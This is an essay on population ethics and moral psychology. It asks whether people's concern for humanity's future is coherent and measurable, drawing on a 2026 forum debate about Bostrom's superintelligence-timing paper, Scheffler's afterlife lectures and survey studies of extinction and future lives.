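# Whether people's concern for humanity's future is coherent, and whether what they would want for it on reflection can be known

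## The question and the terms it needs

Most people think that human extinction would be bad and that humanity ought to prevent it. They agree much less about why it would be bad or what they would give up to avoid it, and the same person may answer differently when the question is worded differently. Philosophers and psychologists study this concern for humanity's future. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. One of its questions is whether a future without people would be worse for anyone. Moral psychologists use surveys and experiments to find out what people judge and how stable their judgments are. Other philosophers ask whether there is a fact about what a person would want after thinking a matter through, and whether anyone could find it out.

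The answers matter when someone defends or criticizes a policy by pointing to what people want for humanity. A government that plans to keep nuclear waste sealed for centuries relies on some claim about what people want, and so does a critic who calls the expense pointless because voters care about the present.

### An exchange in February 2026

A short argument on an internet forum brought most of these issues together. It began with a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher best known for his work on threats to human survival. Bostrom asked when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive now count. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy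 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. His later models add safety research and a discount on distant benefits, and in many cases they favour waiting. Bostrom also writes that the analysis does not on its own imply any policy.

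How this model counts losses matters more here than the number. If everyone dies, it counts a loss of 40 years for each person alive and leaves out the people who would otherwise have been born later.

That omission follows from a person-affecting view, the view that an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people. On this view, a couple that decides against having a third child harms no child, because there is no child who misses out. If the couple has the child and then neglects it, things have gone badly for that child. Some versions of the view also count people who do not exist yet but will. Bostrom's version counts existing people, and he contrasts it with an impersonal perspective, which counts all the future generations that may or may not come to exist.

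*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site, where Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that a count of healthy life-years leaves out some of what ordinary people alive today care about. He wrote that they want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. In the paper, he had discussed the ones about family and reckoned that concern for grandchildren (a reason to wait) and concern for grandparents (a reason to hurry) might roughly cancel. He assigned the wish that the world not end to a separate analysis from the impersonal perspective, which he had put off and might never write.

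Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, argued more forcefully that considering existing people is not the same as adopting a person-affecting view, because existing people care about those who will come after them. He said most people's concern about "the future of humanity" is "really quite strong", though he did not think it particularly coherent, since hardly any ethical behaviour of large populations is. His best evidence was that governments consider the climate decades ahead when they regulate, and plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. He also imagined everyone in the world becoming infertile but living out a happy life, and said any elected politician would call this a catastrophe.

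Matthew Barnett, a writer who favours faster AI development, asked how anyone would test the claim that people care strongly about humanity's future, and said that almost every measure he could think of seemed to falsify it. He argued that people discount the future heavily in their own finances, birth rates are falling across the world, and political debate is nearly all about the living. Climate change is an exception, but emissions keep rising. He also cited a survey finding from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) that people want extinction prevented but do not judge it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity barely survives. Barnett granted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but denied that it is clearly strong enough to outweigh their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive. People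 might feel more strongly on reflection, but he called that speculative and asked how anyone could know.

In another branch of the discussion, Bostrom wrote that governments follow no single moral view consistently, but that "benefit currently existing citizens" describes them less badly than neutral concern for all possible future people. States spend much less on nuclear waste and climate than on amenities for the present population, and they run up debts that later generations will have to pay. Habryka accepted that governments do not weigh future people equally with present ones, and guessed that he does not either. But he objected that Bostrom's model was indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive stays happy, which he considered very different from caring less about future people.

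Habryka has the stronger argument on this point. Bostrom compared two extreme descriptions and showed which is closer to what governments do. A government that gave its citizens' unborn grandchildren half the weight of its citizens, and everyone later a little less, would also be closer to the first description, yet it would still go to great lengths to avoid extinction. The spending figures are also hard to interpret because a sound precaution may cost less than a pension system. Bostrom's comparison is therefore compatible with a good deal of public concern, though this doesn't show that the concern is as strong as Habryka believes.

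Barnett's appeal to moral philosophers has a similar gap. He pointed out that explicit support for longtermism is still a minority position among them, and said elsewhere in the thread that most people are not longtermists. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or the main one, in many decisions made today. Suppose a town council can either repair the swimming pool this summer or seal an old dump that will poison the groundwater in 500 years. A longtermist councillor gives the dump great weight, because over the centuries far more people will drink the water than will ever use the pool. Bostrom's earlier writing helped to found this outlook, and Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, a commentary on the working paper, called the paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of him. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*,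 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts the argument in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that preventing extinction is worth far more than speeding up technology, because faster technology might at best save billions of lives, whereas extinction would eliminate the whole future.

Barnett finds this weighting repugnant. He argues that it makes the billions now alive negligible beside more than 10²³ potential people. Many people would share his reaction and could still care a great deal whether humanity survives the century. Likewise, the councillor who votes for the pool may still care about the groundwater. The number of longtermists is therefore a poor measure of how common the more modest concern is.

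### What people say, what they do, and what they would want

The two sides also relied on different kinds of evidence, and it helps to name them. A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another, shown in a choice or in an answer to a question. Someone who takes tea when a host offers tea or coffee shows a preference for tea, as does someone who says "tea, please" before the host has made either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), disciplines analyse preference differently, and no one has yet produced a treatment that serves them all. The simple definition is enough here, though people's choices and answers do not always agree.

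Economists and psychologists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, from revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour suggests they prefer. The two can conflict, as when a man tells his doctor that he wants to get fit but has not used his gym membership since January. He states a preference for exercise, but his behaviour seems to reveal a preference for not exercising.

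The birth rates and emissions Barnett cites are evidence of revealed preference, and his survey is evidence of stated preference. Habryka also used both kinds of evidence, nuclear waste policy for revealed preference and the politician's reply for stated preference, though he predicted the reply rather than observed it.

Each kind of evidence needs interpretation before it can show anything about concern for humanity. We can infer a preference from behaviour only if we know what the person believes and what the choice can affect. A couple who stop at one child may want very much for humanity to continue, but their decision makes almost no difference to whether it does. Much the same is true of a driver who fills the tank. What people say is also hard to interpret. In a footnote, Bostrom lists several reasons why stated preferences over AI timing might not match a person's own narrow interest: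 people may hold different beliefs about the risks, think of a grandchild or of possible future generations, misunderstand their own interests, or shade their answers to sound respectable. Most of these would distort a survey about extinction too, but concern for future generations is what such a survey is meant to detect.

Barnett's last question was about preference on reflection, which neither a survey nor a record of behaviour shows directly. A preference on reflection, or reflective preference, is what a person would prefer after better information, clearer thought or more deliberation, by some specified standard. Suppose a woman prefers the cheaper of two flats but doesn't know that trains run under its bedroom until midnight. If the standard is knowing the facts about both flats, her preference on reflection may well be for the more expensive one. But if the standard is living in each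 for a month, she may find that she sleeps through the trains and still prefer the cheaper one. The phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies the standard, and the thread's participants didn't specify one.

Both sides nevertheless needed the idea of what people would want. Habryka said that Bostrom's assumption was remote from how governments decide and even more remote from how people would want humanity to decide, and he thought a policy analysis should aim at the latter. What people would want goes beyond what they have said or done so far. Barnett's doubt therefore applies to Habryka's standard, and it would apply equally to any claim to know that reflective people care mainly about the living.

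The dispute also arises within the person-affecting view. Another commenter in the thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noted that many people who hold such views care about preferences as well as welfare. If an existing person strongly wants humanity to survive in the long run, a person-affecting view that includes people's preferences has to count that goal. Barnett's reply to this line of thought was that people care mostly about themselves, their families and their friends, so counting preferences would give largely the same result as counting welfare. Whether he is right depends on facts about people's concern, which we can't establish by argument within population ethics.

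### Four questions in one

The exchange mixed four questions: what the concern is for, how strong it is, whether it is coherent, and whether anyone can know what form it would take on reflection. Habryka called the concern "quite strong" but "not particularly" coherent. He saw no tension between these answers, and he was right, as the example of a made-up family can show.

Concern for humanity's future is coherent when the preferences and judgments behind it don't conflict. This usually requires that rewording a choice not change which option the person prefers. Coherence is separate from strength. Suppose a woman gives a tenth of her salary to a group that tracks asteroids. She would march against a physics experiment with a one in a hundred chance of ending humanity, but would let it go ahead if the newspapers called it 99 per cent safe. Her concern is strong but incoherent, because she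 ranks the options differently under two descriptions of the same risk. Her brother's concern is coherent but weak. He prefers humanity's survival to its extinction however the question is worded, but he would rather have a week's holiday than contribute anything to that survival.

Their father would give up nearly everything he owns to keep the farm in the family for another two centuries. He speaks about "the future" with more feeling than either of his children, and he never contradicts himself. But the future he wants is one with his heirs on that land. A survey that recorded only strength of feeling would group him with his daughter, who has no interest in the farm.

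Coherence also doesn't settle what a person would want on reflection. If someone showed the daughter the two newspapers side by side, she would probably see the conflict and choose one answer, quite possibly the cautious one. The son's answers don't conflict, but he has never spent an hour thinking about what the next thousand years might contain, and it is hard to say whether a month of reading would change his ranking. What he would want on reflection may therefore be harder to predict than what she would want, even though his current preference is more coherent.

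Whether a concern is strong depends on what it is compared with. Barnett compared people's concern for humanity's future with their stake in their own health and their parents' lives, while Habryka compared it with indifference. The daughter is clearly not indifferent, but she might still choose her mother's cancer treatment over the asteroid fund. Both men could therefore be describing the same public correctly.

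The comparison also requires knowing what the concern is for, and Habryka's examples differ on this point. Sealing nuclear waste protects people who will live near the site in 300 years, assuming anyone does. A voter could support it simply out of reluctance to poison anyone, without having a view on whether humanity should last that long. In the infertility case, everyone alive has a happy life and no one dies early, but no more children are born, so there are no future people to harm. Anyone who finds that outcome terrible must be objecting to something other than harm to future people, which might be the loss of the lives that would have followed, the unfinished projects of the living, the end of the species, or a lonely old age in a world without children.

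## What people care about when they care about humanity's future

People may find Habryka's infertility case terrible for at least four reasons. They may care about how well future people's lives go, and perhaps how many good lives there are. They may want humanity itself to continue, much as someone may want tigers to continue without wanting any particular number of happy tigers. They may care about something more particular, such as a family, a nation, a language or a body of knowledge. Or they may need successors for the sake of their own lives now, because much of what they do would seem pointless if nobody came after them.

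These four things usually go together. A woman who teaches her grandchildren Welsh may want all of them, and she ordinarily doesn't need to tell them apart, because a future in which humanity survives and does well would give her most of what she wants. Philosophers use imaginary cases to separate them.

### Scheffler's two scenarios

The best-known cases come from Scheffler's two lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), later included in his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He does not believe in the usual kind of afterlife, and his claims are mainly about people who share his disbelief.

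Suppose you will live to a normal age, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler expects that few people would be indifferent to this, and he infers that people care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few would decide whether the collision was bad by weighing the joys it would end against the torments. Many activities would lose their appeal. Cancer researchers now work cheerfully even though they know they may die before a cure arrives, but they might well give up if the asteroid were coming, because a cure may be decades away and would help hardly anyone before the collision. People would also have less reason to reform an institution or to have children.

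The asteroid also kills everyone you love, and horror at that could explain much of the reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a child for more than 25 years. No one dies early, but humanity will die out with its youngest members. Scheffler finds it plausible that such a world would sink into apathy and despair, and that even books, food and sex might lose some of their attraction. He does not insist on these details, because he needs only what he calls the afterlife conjecture, which is that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

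His argument then runs as follows:

1. Everyone now alive will die before long. People know this, do not treat it as a catastrophe, and go on valuing what they do.
2. If people learned that nobody would ever have children again, they would treat it as a catastrophe, and much of what they do would lose its value for them.
3. For those alive, the infertile world differs from ours only in that nobody new comes into existence.
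4. So, in this respect, the arrival of people we do not know matters more to us than our own survival and the survival of those we love.

Scheffler considers two more ordinary explanations for the despair in step 2. People might only be shocked that the future they expected won't happen, but he doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would despair any less. He thinks they would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. People might also despair for selfish reasons, since the last generation will have nobody to nurse it. Scheffler finds it incredible that, even if robots did the nursing, people would contemplate the end of humanity as calmly as they now contemplate their own deaths. Both replies are conjectures about how people would feel, and he presents them as such.

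Scheffler's main claim is that people's ability to find other things worthwhile depends more on humanity's survival than on their own. This is also narrower than it sounds, because people could depend on humanity's survival in this way and still do very little to protect it, much as they depend on a water supply they never think about.

### Objections from Wolf and Hiller

In *The Significance of Doomsday*, a commentary printed with the lectures, Wolf (2013) agrees that confidence that humanity will continue plays an enormous part in how people understand the value of their activities. But she argues that people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their present existence, and that this would motivate them to live worthwhile lives.

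In *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, Timmerman distinguishes how people would react to humanity's coming extinction from how they ought to react. Timmerman imagines a sculptor, Alice, who is carving ice for a one-night exhibition. Nobody may photograph the sculpture, and it will melt by dawn. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still admire the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value her work less.

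Scheffler can accept much of this. He already grants that relief from severe pain would still matter, and he expects friendship to remain quite important. He also allows that people might be wrong to lose confidence in some activities, such as intellectual ones, though they would not be wrong about cancer research. But he denies that comforting illusions would help. If someone offered the last generation a drug that made them believe humanity would survive, they would not expect it to make their projects worthwhile again. People therefore seem to think that the value of what they do depends on others actually living after them. Wolf may be right that the last generation would find new reasons to live well, but they would be looking for them because they had lost many of the reasons they had before.

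Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, objects to this logic. In the infertile world, people now alive do not live on indefinitely, and nobody succeeds them. Horror at lacking both goods does not show which one people value more. Hiller compares this to a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples is no disaster while she has the oranges, but if she then loses the oranges too, she will die. This does not show that oranges matter more than apples, since she could have lost them in the opposite order.

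Hiller illustrates the mistake with made-up values. Suppose people value a world in which they live indefinitely and also have successors at 11,000, our own world at 10,000, and the infertile world at 100. Going from indefinite to ordinary life lowers the value by 1,000, and losing successors as well lowers it by another 9,900, so successors seem to matter far more. But Scheffler's scenarios leave open the value of a world in which people now alive live indefinitely without successors. If they value that world at 10,500, they would give up all future generations to live indefinitely. Hiller suspects that many people would make this trade, though he calls this an armchair conjecture and wants social scientists to test it. He also doubts that people accept death as calmly as Scheffler says, given how many believe in an afterlife.

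Scheffler offers one direct choice, between dying sooner while humanity survives long after you and living longer while everyone else dies at once. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation. But the longer life would be a solitary one, which few people would want even if they cared nothing for posterity, so his choice doesn't show how much he values humanity's survival.

Hiller's objection succeeds against the ranking in step 4. It is weaker against the claim that mortal people would be devastated to learn that they had no successors. He is willing to grant that claim, but replies that they might care about others only because their own lives are so short. Perhaps the concern would fade if people lived for thousands of years, but people who live for eighty still have it. The missing comparison becomes important when much longer lives are possible, as in Bostrom's model of superintelligence,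 because we cannot learn from Scheffler's scenarios how people would weigh such lives against the risk to everyone who might come later.

Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), rests on attachments people already have, and most of it does not require the ranking. In a review, the Oxford philosopher Greaves distinguishes four kinds of reason the book gives for caring about humanity's future. People have an interest in humanity's survival because it gives value to much of what they do. Many also love humanity, and the prospect of its destruction distresses them as the prospect of losing a person would. They value beautiful singing, hilarious jokes and family celebrations, which would vanish if humanity did. Finally, there is a kind of reciprocity between generations, since future people depend on us to exist and we depend on them for the worth of our projects.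 None of these is simply a wish for future people to have as much welfare as possible.

### Cases that separate the four concerns

Sterility threatens nearly everything people might care about in the future. Other cases threaten only some of these things. The table shows how someone with only one of the four concerns would probably judge three such cases.

| What the person cares about | Painless universal sterility | A long, small humanity or a short, large one | Replacement by very different successors |
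|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of future people | A loss only if it is better for more happy people to exist | No preference if total welfare is equal | No loss if the successors live equally well |
| Continued existence of humanity | A loss | Prefers the long one | A loss, unless the successors count as human |
| Particular things, such as a nation or a language | A loss | Prefers whichever keeps them going longer | Depends on whether the successors preserve them |
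| Meaning in present lives | A loss | Either, if both last long enough | Depends on whether the successors take up our projects |

In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked participants about a version of the middle case. One example compared 1 million people alive at a time for 300,000 years with 1 billion at a time for 300 years. Both come to 300 billion person-years, or 4 billion lives if everyone lived to 75, and the researchers also kept total happiness equal. People preferred the smaller, longer-lasting population. A concern for total welfare cannot explain this preference, and the researchers conclude that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond welfare.

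The source is a conference abstract that reports neither the number of participants nor the size of the majority, so it is weak evidence of how common the preference is. The researchers suspected that knowing humanity will last gives people a greater sense of personal meaning, and planned a second study to test this. Scheffler's lectures give some reason to doubt this, because he thinks people need humanity to survive only for a healthy and indefinitely long time after their own deaths. He thinks this is why it is funny when a boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* refuses to do his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Three centuries might be enough for most people's projects, in which case a preference for 300,000 years looks more like a wish for humanity to continue for its own sake. Participants may also have pictured a catastrophe 300 years from now and recoiled from how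 close it was.

Handfield, in *A good exit*, considers almost the same choice and comes to a different judgment. He imagines a dense population that lasts a short time and a sparse one that lasts a long time, and pairs every life in one with an equally good life in the other. He sees no reason to prefer either. For individuals, he finds it plausible that a long life, like Haydn's, is better than a short one, like Mozart's, with the same achievements. But he doubts that a species has a life story that an early end could cut short. Handfield admits that it is hard to argue about intrinsic value without assuming the answer, and someone who wants humanity to last a long time could reply that its history doesn't have to form a story for its length to matter.

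### Who counts as humanity

The wish for humanity to continue has no definite content until someone decides who would count as continuing it. Scheffler asks how we would react if humans were about to disappear but a new species of intelligent persons was about to emerge on earth. If the new species restored our confidence in what we do, then perhaps we care about persons, whatever their species. If only successors with our values could restore it, then human beings with alien values could not. Scheffler suspects that the new species would be some consolation but not as good as our own survival, since we want humans to continue even though we know that their values will change, in some ways for the worse.

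Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a harder case. No human organisms remain, but computers run billions of minds descended from scans of human brains. Each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many people would find this very different from extinction as they usually picture it. Mogensen argues that whether to call these minds human depends on why we care about human survival. Someone who wants to conserve an existing thing of value will look for bodies and minds like ours, while someone who cares about the values that govern the future can accept very alien descendants, provided that they came to differ from us for good reasons. The question matters less over short periods, because anything that ends humanity this century will probably end *Homo sapiens* too.

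Handfield thinks cultural continuity matters most. If aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to achieve exactly what we hope our descendants will, it would do nothing for us, because they would not be continuing anything of ours. On this view, our descendants could change their biology a great deal and still be the right successors, while biological humans who had abandoned everything we value might not be.

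### Whether welfare could explain the rest

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers one response to the objection that people care about all these things only because they make for good lives. He rejects the idea that we should preserve humanity in order to add happy lives to the world. He argues that in many cases an additional worthwhile life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, because welfare is valuable only if somebody exists to enjoy it. Parents have good reason to make their child happy, but a couple does not have the same sort of reason to have a child because it would be happy.

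Frick suggests that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. When something can last if people look after it, such as a species or a language, valuing it properly includes wanting it to survive. Loving a concert, by contrast, doesn't involve wanting it never to end. Frick does not say how strong a reason this gives us to want humanity to survive, so we can't work out from the argument how much a government should spend on it.

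Handfield's case is that the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial, meaning that they depend on particular people's attachments and projects. Humanity will die out at some point, so we can only influence when. Whichever generation comes last will see its projects stop. In his model, the wellbeing of generation *i* is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

where *p*ᵢ stands for the goods that the generation produces and enjoys itself, *s*ᵢ(*n*) for what it gains when later generations carry on its projects, and *n* for the total number of generations. Adding a generation usually increases *s* for the people already alive. This gives people near the end a powerful reason to want successors, but people thousands of years earlier do not share it to the same degree.

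Handfield allows that the good lives of extra generations may also be an impartial reason for humanity to continue. But he expects the universe to become so hostile in the very distant future that new lives will be wretched. The last people might still want successors for the sake of their own projects, even though it would be impartially better to have none.

Greaves gives the welfare-based reply. On a fairly conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent would mean a billion fewer lives in expectation, about as many as would be lost if a tenth of the world's population were killed. She finds it somewhat grotesque to compare this loss with the satisfaction people now alive get from knowing that someone will come after them. Scheffler denies that his view is so self-interested. He says future people matter to us, and not solely because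 their existence serves us. Greaves answers that his reasons of interest then add nothing to his other reasons, and that his appeals to love and to what people value mostly describe the fact that we care. In her view, future generations matter, decent people recognise this, and their love of humanity grows out of that recognition.

This may be the right account of why people *should* care, but it fits their actual concern less well. If they cared only about welfare, the participants who compared two equally happy humanities should have had no preference. Their concern should also depend on whether the future will contain more good than bad, which is far from settled. Mogensen notes that Derek Parfit, a founder of population ethics, only leaned towards thinking that all of future history would be worth it, and that some philosophers would welcome our extinction because of how we treat animals.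 Yet hardly anyone settles that question before hoping that humanity survives. Greaves can still say that these people are mistaken, but then she is correcting their concern rather than describing it.

### Several concerns at once

Some answers that look inconsistent may therefore come from caring about more than one thing. Suppose a woman says that universal sterility would be a disaster, even if it were painless. She would rather have a small humanity for 300,000 years than a large one for 300, and she sees nothing good in just adding another billion happy people. Her answers conflict if she cares only about total welfare, but they are consistent if she wants humanity to continue and wants whoever is alive to do well.

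This defence can be too easy, because a philosopher can make almost any set of answers look coherent by adding a new object of concern after each one. A person's concerns must also yield a consistent ranking of the options when those concerns compete. Suppose she has to choose between a struggling human population and flourishing successors who have inherited nothing from us. She could coherently prefer the humans because they are human, or the successors because they are happy. But if she chooses to save the humans when asked which group to save, and chooses to give up the humans when asked which group to give up, her answers conflict, and having several concerns does not remove the conflict.

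## Whether what people say about humanity's future matches what they do

Barnett's survey evidence came from Schubert and colleagues, who tested a prediction by Parfit. Parfit imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war. He chose the difference between the two wars, because killing everyone also prevents everything humanity might have gone on to do.

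The researchers first asked 183 Americans about extinction in general. 78 per cent called it bad, and the group's average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then gave larger groups a milder version of Parfit's comparison, with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the step from no deaths to 80 per cent or the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse. The researchers counted those who chose the second step as judging extinction uniquely bad.

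Each participant saw one of up to five versions. The control version gave only the outcomes. Another replaced the people with zebras, and in a third the catastrophes made people sterile instead of killing them. In the salience version, participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences, and read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In the utopia version, they read that a surviving humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

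Of the people who gave the expected ranking, the table shows the share who judged extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers people who named reducing existential risk, which includes extinction risk, as their most important cause.

| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | Risk reducers (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
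| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not used | not used |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not used | not used |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | not used | not used |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The salience version mainly redirects attention, since a careful reader of the control version could have worked out most of what it adds. The rise from 23 to 50 per cent therefore suggests that many people had not thought beyond the immediate deaths. But some may have taken the reminder, part of which was in bold, as a hint about the right answer. Others may have assumed that a world that lost 80 per cent of its people would never recover, in which case the reminder also changed the facts they were judging.

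The utopia version changes the facts, so someone could consistently choose the first step in the control version and the second step here. The zebra and sterilisation versions also describe different events. Schubert and colleagues used them to test whether people focus on the victims, and the British results support the idea that they do. In the American sample, though, the rise from 19 to 29 per cent under sterilisation was not statistically significant.

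Even the control result is weak evidence that people care little about the future, because someone could care about it a great deal and still answer with the majority. With 8 billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. If humanity would otherwise recover, the second step is worse than the first only for someone who thinks losing the whole future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought that loss was as bad as 4 billion deaths would still answer with the majority.

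The risk reducers met this standard without prompting, which suggests that answers to the question are related to behaviour. But the researchers recruited them through the social media groups and newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many had probably met Parfit's argument before, so the result doesn't show whether they took up the cause because they already held this judgment or came to hold it through their involvement.

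Participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were also more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. The test measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind. The association was small in the American sample, with an odds ratio of 1.2. The paper gives 1.6 for the British sample, but this may be a misprint for 1.16, which matches the coefficient of 0.15 printed beside it. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view. But scores on such a test may not indicate reflective preferences, and they may partly measure cognitive ability.

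### How high a priority people give it

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how preventing extinction compares with society's other tasks. Their five studies had 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent. The median American said extinction would have to be 30 per cent likely before preventing it became the very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent.

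*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online survey of 395 Americans, also found a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of extinction within 100 years. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3.1 per cent of participants said extinction would happen within 100 years. The findings are compatible, since someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent does not expect extinction to happen.

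How much priority a risk should get depends on what extra effort would achieve, as well as on how many deaths to expect. A threshold of 30 per cent may therefore be reasonable, even though a 5 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths means 400 million expected deaths. In one of the American samples, 92 per cent thought that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly, but someone can believe this and still expect another billion dollars to do more good in hospitals.

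In the same American sample of 185 people, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be to justify that priority, 71 per cent gave a figure above their own estimate of its likelihood, which implies that it should not be the highest priority. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile.

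People also gave extinction a much higher priority when they considered it on its own. The median participant in this sample thought that 11 per cent of the world's income should be spent on reducing the risk, and believed that 2 per cent already was. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes.

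Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by reasoning with them. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants how likely a risk to a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. They hoped the comparison would show how much more is at stake in extinction. The city question lowered the median likelihood required for extinction to become the top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but it did not significantly change how people divided resources between extinction and five current issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher numbers favour preventing extinction, the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

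In the other experiment, 568 Americans either took or skipped a 10 to 15 minute course in expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. Most of those who took it answered the practice questions correctly. Even so, their average priority score was −0.69, against −0.68 for those who skipped it. The course also unintentionally lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent.

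Coleman and colleagues conclude that these priorities seem relatively fixed. Their two control groups give some reason for doubt, because they averaged 0.54 and −0.68 on what seems to be the same scale. The first group had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, and the second had not. The scenario may not explain the difference, because the studies used separate samples a couple of months apart. But even if a short course in expected value does little to change people's priorities, those priorities could still depend a good deal on what people have just been thinking about.

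### Lives now and lives later

Extinction this century would kill many people who are already alive, so even someone who cares only about them has reason to fear it. Questions about saving lives at different dates better isolate concern for later people. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, put such questions to about 3,000 American households. A typical question described two pollution programmes that cost the same, one that would save 100 lives now and another that would save 200 lives in 25 years.

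By varying the numbers, the researchers estimated how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today. The answer was 2.3 lives after five years, 6 after 25 years and about 45 after 100 years. If *N* lives in *T* years are worth one life now, the annual discount rate *r* satisfies

*N* = e^(*rT*), so *r* = ln(*N*) / *T*

This gives a discount rate of about 17 per cent over five years, 7 per cent over 25 years and 4 per cent over a century. People therefore discount most steeply over the first few years. If the median respondent had applied the five-year rate throughout, they would have valued one life today as much as about 17 million lives a century from now, instead of 45.

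Respondents' choices varied widely around these averages. When asked to choose, 47 per cent preferred saving 100 lives today to saving 7,000 lives in a century. At each time horizon, about 10 per cent chose the programme that saved lives in the future even when it saved fewer.

Many of those who always chose the present gave reasons other than future lives mattering less. In the group whose questions covered 25 to 100 years, 31 per cent of these respondents said technology would provide other ways to save people later, and 15 per cent said the future is uncertain. Another 32 per cent said one should live day by day, which comes closer to a real preference for the present. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that people who appealed to technology may have been answering a different question, because the researchers wanted them to take the number of lives saved as given.

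Answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. When 401 people answered different versions of these questions, the apparent value of future lives varied widely, and many versions showed no preference for the present generation. Even with money, people gave a median answer of $10,000 when asked what sum in 30 years would be as good as $100 today, but $50 when asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in 30 years. The first answer makes a future dollar worth a hundredth of a present one, and the second makes it worth half. A single discount rate for future lives may therefore depend more on how the question was asked than on how much people care about those lives.

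Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, tried to separate uncertainty from distance in time. In their first study, 246 Americans chose between saving one person now for certain and trying to save ten people who would live 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now, with a stated chance of success between 0 and 100 per cent. Someone who cared only about the expected number of lives saved would choose the ten whenever that chance was above 10 per cent.

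As the chance of success rose, more people chose to save the ten. But they demanded a higher chance the further in the future the ten lived, so the stated uncertainty does not fully explain the preference for the present. Participants may not have believed the stated chances, however, since it is hard to imagine being 90 per cent sure of saving someone in 100,000 years. Later experiments in the series suggested that people's sense of certainty affects how much concern they show for future generations, rather than the other way round.

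In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos asked roughly 500 Americans how far into the future their moral concern extends. The questions went up to 50 generations of 25 years each. On average, concern fell to zero after 28 generations, or about 700 years. Participants thought government should consider about 16 generations when making laws.

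The answers had a standard deviation of 21 generations, close to the maximum of about 25 for that average on a scale from 0 to 50. Many people must therefore have answered near 0 or near 50, so the average, which has concern running out in the 2700s, does not describe a typical American. The measure also counts any moral concern above zero, however slight, so it shows how far people's concern reaches but little about what they would give up.

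A second group of about 500 guessed how other Americans would answer. They put the average reach of moral concern at 21 generations instead of 28, and the number of generations that government should consider at 13 instead of 16. Both guesses were too low, though the errors were fairly small compared with the spread of opinion. Americans may therefore underestimate support for protecting the future.

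### The inference from behaviour

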